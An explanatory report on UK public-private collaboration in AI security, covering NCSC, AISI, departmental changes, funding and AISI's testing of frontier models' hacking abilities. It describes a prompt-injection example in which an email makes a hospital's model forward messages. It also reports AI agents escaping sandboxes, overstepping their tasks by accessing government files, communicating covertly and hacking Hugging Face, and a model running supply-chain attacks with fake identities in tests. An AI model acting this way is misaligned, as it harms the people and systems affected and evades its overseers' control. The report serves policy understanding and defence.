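# Public-private collaboration on AI security in UK national security policy

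## What does working with firms on AI security involve?

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting the country from attacks or accidents that AI makes possible. In the United Kingdom, both depend heavily on private companies. A handful of firms, most of them American, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These frontier developers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Other companies run most of the country's critical national infrastructure, meaning services such as energy, water, health and finance whose loss would seriously harm the country. Two government bodies do much of the specialist work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence and cyber agency GCHQ, advises the public and firms on cyber security and helps handle serious incidents. The AI Security Institute (AISI)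 tests frontier models and researches their risks.

Ministers tend to call any arrangement between these bodies and the companies a partnership. The word can refer to a paid contract or a brief statement of intent, and "AI security" has almost as wide a range of meanings.

### Four tasks under one name

Part of AI security is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of software. Organisations in every sector are connecting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to their services, and the NCSC warns that AI systems have security weaknesses of their own. Suppose a hospital lets a model read its inbox and draft replies. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. The model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text it reads, so it may comply. This attack, called prompt injection,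 doesn't require a stolen password. The developer can train the model to resist such attacks, but it is probably safer for the hospital to limit what the model can do.

Defending against attackers who use AI is a much wider job because it concerns every computer, including those that run no AI. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. In a 2025 forecast, the NCSC put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it. A water company that cannot stop its pumps for every update may not be able to install fixes that quickly. The agency's analysts expected a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace and a large share that do not. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* gave a blunter warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure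 within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open. The concern also extends beyond hacking. AISI's original remit included the chance that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?*, and in 2025 the government gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

Using AI for defence rests on the idea that a model able to find flaws for an intruder can also find them for the system's owner. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and detecting threats among the uses. Government departments have tried it on their own networks, and two pilots helped them find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI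 risks* (2026). Some of these may not have been flaws that an attacker could use.

An AI system can also cause a security incident without any attacker. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, and the Cabinet Office uses "loss of control" for cases where such autonomous systems evade human oversight. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing the harmless task of researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government site for Medicare data. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had again escaped a "sandbox", a sealed environment for running software safely, and paused training for a second time. Days later Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, urged countries to "harden and build defenses" in an interview for *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build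 defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026).

Government interest in loss of control over AI has varied. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, Invezz reported that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI running amok. By October 2026, the NCSC and AISI were working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, reasoning that it could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

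In practice these tasks overlap. An agent that repairs a hospital's servers is a defensive tool, but an attacker can target it, and it can also go wrong without being attacked. A government that buys more AI for defence therefore has more AI to protect and supervise.

### What each side holds

The usual argument for joint work is that neither side has everything it needs. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told the NCSC's annual conference in April that government has secret intelligence on threats, built up over decades, while industry has speed and the engineers to build at scale. He did not mention that industry also has the models and the computing power that trains and runs them. The state can buy the use of both, but it does not own a frontier model.

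The government has fewer people working on AI than the firms do. Narayan (2026) writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". Jarvis said that Anthropic was expanding its UK operations to hold 800 employees. The comparison is rough because many of those 800 will not be researchers, but Anthropic is only one company and its main base is outside Britain.

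Firms also make most of the decisions that determine whether an attack succeeds. They choose when to install a fix, how much to spend on spare systems and which suppliers to trust. Jarvis conceded that no government could make those choices for them, but he still called the cyber security of British business a matter of national security. His example was the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, whose losses he compared to the damage from hundreds of masked criminals smashing up dealerships.

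Besides intelligence, the state has legal power and responsibility for the public. A company answers to its owners and customers, while ministers have to answer for a power cut whoever caused it. Narayan argued that a government needs its own experts as well as laws. His example was the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. For frontier models, the UK currently has the experts but not the law. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and only legislation could change that.

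Nationality also complicates collaboration, because most frontier developers answer to the US government before the British one. This is one reason for the talk of sovereign capability, meaning technology the UK can run and control without another country's permission. When the Chancellor announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October, a minister said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

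### The forms a partnership takes

People who work on AI security use "public-private partnership" far more loosely than people in British public finance, where it long meant a contract of several decades under which a company financed, built and ran a road or a hospital. Here it means a continuing arrangement in which a public body and a private firm each contribute something the other lacks, such as money, staff, information or access, towards a shared security aim. A one-off purchase barely fits that definition, and regulation does not fit it because a firm cannot decline. Both are still included in the comparison because the government can fall back on them when firms no longer cooperate voluntarily.

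| Form | Who pays | Who has a duty | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model access | Each side covers its own costs | Nobody, in law | Early use of a model, in return for findings about its weaknesses |
| Jointly funded research | Government, with partners adding money, staff or facilities | Whoever signs the grant or contract, for that project | Research results, and tools that firms may later sell |
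| Secondment | Usually the employer, which keeps paying the salary | The individual, through vetting and secrecy rules | Skills for the state; experience and contacts for the firm |
| Information sharing | Each side runs its own end | Usually nobody, beyond confidentiality terms | Warnings from the state, reports and technical data from firms |
| Procurement | Government | Both sides, by contract | Money for a product or service |
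| Codes of practice and pledges | The firm that adopts them | Nobody, in law | Guidance and public credit, in return for a promise |
| Regulation | Mostly the regulated firm | Every firm the law covers | Compliance and incident reports, under threat of penalties |

AISI's best-known work depends on voluntary access to developers' models, and events in autumn 2026 showed how fragile that arrangement is. In September the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. No company had broken a legally enforceable agreement. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

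Such cooperation often rests on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that normally has no legal force. AISI has one with Google DeepMind for joint research. Another, signed with Anthropic in February 2025, mainly concerned AI in public services. Invezz found no financial terms in the announcement, and the government said it would seek similar deals with other developers. An announced "partnership" with an AI company therefore need not involve money or have much to do with security.

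Jointly funded research has a clearer structure. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) links government with the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Plexal, a London innovation company, brings in the firms. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes a "public-private initiative" to strengthen national security and support commercial advantage, two aims that do not always align.

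Secondment is a smaller form of collaboration and gets less attention. Under the NCSC's Industry 100 scheme, firms lend staff to the agency part time and keep paying them. This gives the state expertise it could not easily hire at civil service salaries, and the firm gets an employee who has seen how the agency thinks. That can look like an unfair advantage to competitors with no staff on secondment.

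Information sharing can operate on a much larger scale than the other forms of collaboration. The NCSC runs a service called Share and Defend, which passes details of malicious websites to industry partners such as internet providers, which then block their customers from reaching them. The service had stopped almost a billion attempts to reach such sites, according to Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked*. That figure counts blocked connections, some of which would have led to no harm, and one person clicking repeatedly can add several to the total.

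In procurement, government has to decide what to buy and what to make itself. Whitehouse and Ellison, both senior NCSC officials, explain that the agency provides services where it is uniquely placed to, leaves others to companies whose work it has checked, and looks for more it can hand over. For critical infrastructure, ministers want to work with companies rather than just buy from them. Jarvis said the state would not secure it with "off-the-shelf vendor solutions" and asked frontier developers to build defences jointly with government. The resulting programme, Cyber Shield, aims to build national cyber defences from AI agents and is open to universities, infrastructure operators, frontier developers and cyber security firms, according to Conventus Law. The Record reports that the agents would run under the control of the organisations that own the systems, which leaves much of the responsibility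 with private operators.

The government uses codes and pledges that are not legally binding. The NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* presents the UK's voluntary code for securing AI systems alongside a matching technical standard. The Cyber Resilience Pledge, which Jarvis announced in April, covers cyber security generally. Companies that sign it promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. In return, the government publicly lists them as examples of good practice, and those that break their promises face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

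Regulation can turn firms' promises into legal duties. The main measure to watch is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen technology providers' obligation to tell customers about significant incidents. In October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as proposed legislation.

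### A short chronology

The NCSC opened in 2016. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and launched LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and other social harms. The pace picked up in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model. Jarvis told the NCSC conference on 22 April that in testing the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws with no fix yet, and that experts had missed some of them for over two decades. In May the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for national cyber defence using AI agents, TechRadar reported. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by early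 July the NCSC was seeking partners to build it as Cyber Shield. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. AISI's access to new models resumed in October, and the next day Narayan announced wider use of AI in government cyber defence and planning for incidents involving agents. The amendment to the Bill followed on 19 October and the Chancellor's £130 million a week later. On 1 December *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the prime minister's call for urgent international agreement on AI that improves itself.

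## Which public bodies are responsible for what?

Until July 2026, most civilian AI policy in Britain sat in one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI was part of DSIT, and DSIT officials answered to Parliament for cyber security across government. Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished the department. A frontier AI developer that wants to discuss security with ministers may now have to deal with three departments instead of one, not counting the Home Office, the intelligence agencies or the armed forces.

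### What moved in July

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, sets out the new arrangement. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, took on AISI, overall AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The Government Digital Service, which builds shared online services, went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which also covers telecoms and online safety.

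In mid-October the AI Security Institute (AISI) still described itself on its website as part of DSIT. DBIST's name appears on some government pages about AI security, more likely because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both departments than because the institute moved there. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed him at both in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September. When Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee later that month, he used only the Cabinet Office's address. A Cabinet Office spokesperson also spoke for the institute in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

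Two smaller transfers affect companies. The Investment Security Unit, which handles cases under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, moved from the Cabinet Office to DBIST. The Act lets ministers block or unwind the purchase of a sensitive business, including some AI companies. This is one of the few binding powers the state has over AI firms, and it is now handled in a different department from the one where staff test AI models. Security vetting moved to a new OneGov Delivery Agency within the Cabinet Office group, so firms that want their engineers cleared for secret work must deal with another body.

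The Cabinet Office argued for breaking up DSIT on the grounds that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services and shouldn't be treated as a separate sector. Onwurah warned that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give DSIT's work the attention it needed (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). Days later she complained that ministers had still not confirmed which teams were going where (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Three secretaries of state eventually wrote jointly to her committee on 8 September (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

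Some evidence that reorganising delays work predates Burnham. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, Mian (2026) told the Public Accounts Committee in May that DSIT would be late carrying out five of the committee's recommendations, partly because of an earlier restructuring. One delayed task was measuring how much outdated technology government still runs. Anyone defending these systems needs that information because old systems are often the hardest to repair. The new deadline was autumn 2026, but ministers had broken up DSIT by then.

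### Tasks, powers and counterparts

The July fact sheet lists no change to GCHQ, the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence. They still divide the work mostly by type of threat, while the civilian departments divide it by policy area.

| Body | Task in AI security | Powers over firms | Main private counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Sets AI strategy, houses AISI, coordinates departments in a crisis | Few of its own; works through contracts and other departments | Frontier developers, government suppliers |
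| AISI | Tests frontier models and researches their risks | None; developers choose whether to take part | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| GCHQ | Gathers intelligence on hostile states and criminals | With a warrant, can require telecoms companies to help intercept messages | Telecoms and technology companies |
| NCSC, part of GCHQ | Advises on cyber security and helps with serious incidents | None; firms can ignore its advice | Infrastructure operators, cyber security firms |
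| Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) | Coordinates departments' response to flaws and attacks | None | Departments' IT suppliers, usually through the department |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5 | Advises on spies, disloyal staff and physical attack | None | Infrastructure operators, technology start-ups |
| Home Office | Leads on crime, including hacking, and oversees MI5 | Proposes criminal law, which the police enforce | Online platforms, banks, firms that suffer attacks |
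| Ministry of Defence and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Protects military networks; researches and tests AI for the forces | Mostly the terms of its contracts | Defence contractors, AI companies |
| DBIST | Runs science and industrial policy; screens takeovers | Can block or unwind a purchase on security grounds | AI start-ups and their investors |
| DCMS | Runs government digital services; oversees telecoms and online safety | Can set security rules for telecoms networks | Telecoms companies, online platforms |

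The public bodies with the most AI expertise have the least power to compel anyone. AISI may find that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release. DBIST can stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but it can't use that power to stop an American company from releasing a model from California. Regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees energy companies, can penalise an operator for poor cyber security, but they don't test frontier models.

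Some of the boundaries between these bodies are harder to apply in a real case. Suppose an employee of an AI company plans to steal a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a rival run a copy. The company would need advice about the same person from both NPSA, which covers staff vetting and access to the building, and the NCSC, which covers the network the file would cross. NPSA is part of MI5, which comes under the home secretary, while the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which comes under the foreign secretary. If the theft succeeds, the police take over the criminal case. The agencies are used to working together, so this division needn't cause problems, but a small start-up may not know whom to contact first.

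The Ministry of Defence protects its own networks and, with GCHQ, runs the National Cyber Force, which hacks hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Companies mostly deal with the ministry as suppliers, although its research laboratory, Dstl, is also a partner in LASR.

GC3 is the hardest body to assign to a department. It is a joint team, and the NCSC's half has not moved. The other half belonged with the officials responsible for government cyber security, whom the July fact sheet doesn't mention. DCMS is a reasonable guess, because it took over the Government Digital Service and helped issue the Cabinet Office's October announcement, in which the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, spoke about protecting public services. In late November, though, Burnham asked the Cabinet Office's most senior official for a review of every department's defences.

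### Who decides

Narayan is a minister of state, one rank below a secretary of state. He attends cabinet but doesn't run a department, and the Cabinet Office has a more senior minister of its own, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. Narayan said in October that Burnham had given him a seat at cabinet because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. Attending cabinet lets him argue for AISI's concerns to the ministers who control money and legislation, but it doesn't give him authority over the NCSC or the Home Office.

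The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is an official unit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The announcement *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the Taskforce will direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, and places responsibility for AISI in the same office. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Prime Minister Burnham, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*. He can therefore reach the prime minister without going through the AI minister. Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads the Taskforce's civil servants, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

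The Taskforce also has to spread AI through the public sector, which can conflict with caution. If AISI found a serious weakness in a model that departments were about to adopt, officials in the same office would have to weigh the finding against their own adoption plans. Sharing an office could get the warning to the right people quickly, but it could also make the warning easier to soften. The two bodies also share people. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

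On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions, by convention, bind the whole government as if the full cabinet had made them. Neither a minister of state nor a taskforce can make decisions that do this. If DBIST wanted to attract an AI company and the Home Office thought the company's product would help criminals, the committee could settle the disagreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the committee two aims, unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely, but doesn't list its members. The committee will probably make decisions and the Taskforce will prepare and carry them out, though in early December it was too soon to know.

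For now, a good deal depends on Burnham himself, and a later prime minister may be less interested. Two days before the announcement, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He also had AISI publish a letter he had received about the growing risks. An institute inside DSIT would probably have found it harder to get that much of a prime minister's attention.

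### How a model with strong hacking skills moves through the system

Anthropic's Mythos, the model behind the government's warnings in April, is a useful case because the developer cooperated. AISI tested it first. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was among a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The access was meant to identify risks early, and AISI's staff could take their findings to Anthropic and to ministers.

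Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April, that serious attacks had long relied on a few highly skilled criminals and that new models were becoming able to do the same work. Liz Kendall was then technology secretary, a post that disappeared with DSIT, and Dan Jarvis was a Cabinet Office minister. Today the same warning could come from Narayan, Lloyd or Jarvis, all of whom spoke for the government on AI threats in October. The technical advice would still come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which also deals with Parliament on the subject. In July it wrote to the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee about frontier models (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

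Most of the repair work then falls to software makers and to operators such as the water company that can't stop its pumps for every update. The NCSC can press them to hurry, and a regulator may take action later if an operator's security was poor. Inside government, GC3 can tell every department about the flaw, but each department must repair its own systems.

Those defences failed in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and the state pension. Burnham said on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission the rapid review of all departments' defences. He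 didn't name the body in charge of the investigation, perhaps only for brevity. His statement does reveal a gap in the law, because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will set rules for water and energy companies, but ministers have promised only to review whether the rules should apply to government services.

It is less clear who would lead if the attacker were an AI agent acting without instructions. In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked Narayan by letter what reporting rules covered such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In his September letter to a different committee, Narayan said that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

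The response plan that the NCSC and AISI are working on will need help from several parties. The NCSC knows how to deal with network intruders, and AISI knows more about how agents behave. Police look for a suspect, but there may not be one. The developer probably has the best records of what the agent did, and may be the only party able to switch it off quickly. If the developer is in California, the first useful action could be to call it and ask for help, but no British law obliges it to respond.

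### Who holds these bodies to account

Parliamentary committees normally mirror government departments, so the July changes unsettled oversight too. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's notice for a hearing on 15 September, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), said it would ask about the splitting of DSIT's work and the new Taskforce. At least two committees take an interest in AISI, but neither exists mainly to scrutinise the Cabinet Office. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during the conference recess. Even if this was only poor diary management in a busy summer, AISI has no statute setting out a duty to report to Parliament, so the committees' access depends on goodwill, much as AISI's own access to models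 does.

Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. The agency doesn't test models, but the field is so small that the state and the companies often want the same people.

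### How much money there is

Several totals for AI security are in circulation, and they overlap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), issued on 24 October ahead of the Budget, lists four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including an AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy
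- £60 million for Cyber Shield

These add up to £415 million, which includes the £130 million for AI cyber defence in the headlines (the last two items combined). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the whole October list at £621 million, which matches the package of more than £600 million that Stan described. The other £206 million is mostly for industrial policy, such as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £18 million for a chip design academy.

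On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This figure and the £621 million come from the same Budget, so adding them would count the new money for AISI and Cyber Shield twice. The £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, is separate, so the best estimate of public money for AI security is £700 million across the two rounds. The statement gives no period for the £500 million, so a reliable annual figure isn't possible.

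The £500 million probably includes biosecurity, although the statement doesn't mention it and no published breakdown confirms it. The inference rests on a newspaper report by Koopman (2026), *Budget 2026*, which gave a combined total of more than £700 million for AI safety and British tech firms. If biosecurity is included, the £500 million covers all £415 million of the October security money and leaves £85 million, perhaps for the schools, hospitals and councils. Adding the £206 million of mostly industrial spending gives £706 million, very close to Koopman's total. If biosecurity is separate, the Budget total rises to £871 million, which a reporter would be unlikely to describe as "more than £700m". Including biosecurity also means there are two different totals of about £700 million, one for security over two spending rounds and the other for security and industry in a single Budget.

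Other sums don't belong in the security total. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the AI Biosecurity Lab free use of their models, through credits worth up to £200 million. This is private support, and it may cost the companies much less than its stated value because they set the prices used to calculate it. In the June debate the Lords minister also spoke of £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, made up of £500 million for investment in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. That £500 million is separate from the Budget figure. The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, may include more figures, some of which could be Budget money under a new name.

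## How does the government test companies' models, and what has that changed?

In a typical test, AISI and a developer agree to work together, the developer hands over a model, AISI's researchers attack it and report what they find, and the institute later publishes some of the results on its website. The developer can stop at any point. The tests have clearly influenced what the government tells people about cyber attacks. Their effect on the models themselves is harder to judge, because most of the public detail comes from the companies.

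### What the companies have agreed to

Three frontier developers have signed memorandums of understanding with the government. Anthropic signed first, in February 2025, and its memorandum is mainly about public services. OpenAI followed that July and Google DeepMind in December. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers security in its last section, after public services and science. In that section, Google DeepMind offers AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", joint research and a fuller exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The company also agrees to explore with the government how AI could help find and fix threats to the country's networks.

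The commercial aims are more specific than the security ones. Google will explore offering departments a "Gemini for Government" version of its Gemini models, and will try to develop a version that follows the national curriculum for England. British scientists get priority access to its research tools. Google therefore hopes to sell models to the same government that tests them. The drafters evidently saw this difficulty, because they added that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in any competition for contracts. That may reassure rival bidders, but the government still has a conflict between testing a model and wanting to adopt it.

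The memorandum lasts 36 months, commits neither party to spending money and has no legal force. It also leaves out most of what a tester would want settled, including a date by which AISI should receive a new model, a minimum time for testing, a promise of a version without safeguards and rules on what AISI may publish. The parties were DSIT, which no longer exists, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The promise therefore comes from an American company, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

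Testing seems to rest more on habit than on this text. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with AISI since the institute opened, two years before anyone signed it. Their post announced a second memorandum, which covers joint research by the company and the institute. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the first research subjects as monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effect on the economy. Isaac and Larter add the social and emotional effects of AI on its users, and neither list includes hacking.

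### Access, testing and publication

The public version of a model has several safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes. A tester with only this version might spend a week getting past the safeguards and learn little about what the model could do without them. AISI's researchers therefore need a version with the safeguards off to measure the model's abilities, and inside knowledge of the safeguards to test how well they work.

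AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, written for a law firm, summarises the companies' own accounts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. AISI's researchers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so outsiders might never have found some of the weaknesses AISI finds. The argument for giving testers this advantage is that they have only days to search, while criminals have no time limit.

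The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how tight the timetable can be. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, on 17 November. That left the company about four days to act on AISI's findings before it released the model. AISI published its results two weeks later, on 1 December.

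Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber security requests and extra vetting for users who wanted fuller access. OpenAI may have planned those measures before AISI's tests began, so the tests may not have prompted them. In its system card, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of the company's scale, and AISI's results supported that rating. Nobody outside the two organisations can say whether a different result would have delayed the launch.

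AISI doesn't publish everything it measures, and it isn't clear how much remains unpublished. During 2025, for example, it ran internal tests of how well freely downloadable models could hack, but it published no analysis of them until mid-2026.

### The American part in access

In the 2025 work, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them. AISI said the result proved the value of working with the United States on AI security. A year later, a White House request kept new models from AISI for 17 days.

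AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before OpenAI published the system card. A seventeen-day delay would have left AISI testing a model already in public use, unless OpenAI had also postponed the launch. AISI's findings would still have been useful to network defenders, but they would have come too late for OpenAI to fix anything before release.

The request concerned new models, so AISI could presumably carry on with those it already had. On 29 September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported tests of how a model behaves. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will later install. GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2% of the simulations, inventing false identities and submitting malicious code to imitation open-source projects.

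The September pause may not be the only case of late or partial access. AISI doesn't appear to publish a list of the models it requested but didn't get, or got without something it needed. When it has no access, ministers have to rely on the developers' own safety tests. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September about the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked Narayan how confident the government was that those tests were robust. The question became more pressing once the White House intervened.

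### Measuring how well a model can hack

AISI's smaller cyber tests are 96 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They come in four grades, from tasks that would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security to expert tasks that call for ten years' experience or more. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

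Each of these tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence and recover when one fails. AISI therefore also builds "cyber ranges", or whole simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

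Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still rising when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), so an attacker who used more tokens might have got further. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and didn't reach the machinery, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack a power station. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones a few months later.

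All of these are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open-weight models take to catch up by finding closed models with about the same scores and counting the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the smaller tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the ranges. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released from January to September 2025.

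The estimate is for the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI is also more confident in its results from the smaller tasks than in those from the ranges, because it used fewer ranges and couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The researchers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly narrower. But the closed models in the comparison all came out before the big improvements of April 2026, and AISI doesn't know whether open models will match those improvements as quickly.

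Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals with little effort.

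### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that tests on networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It responded with Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route for models to find, and its designers followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

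Private companies also supply some of the tools the government uses to test models. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises the firm's ranges to other customers and includes a message of thanks from AISI.

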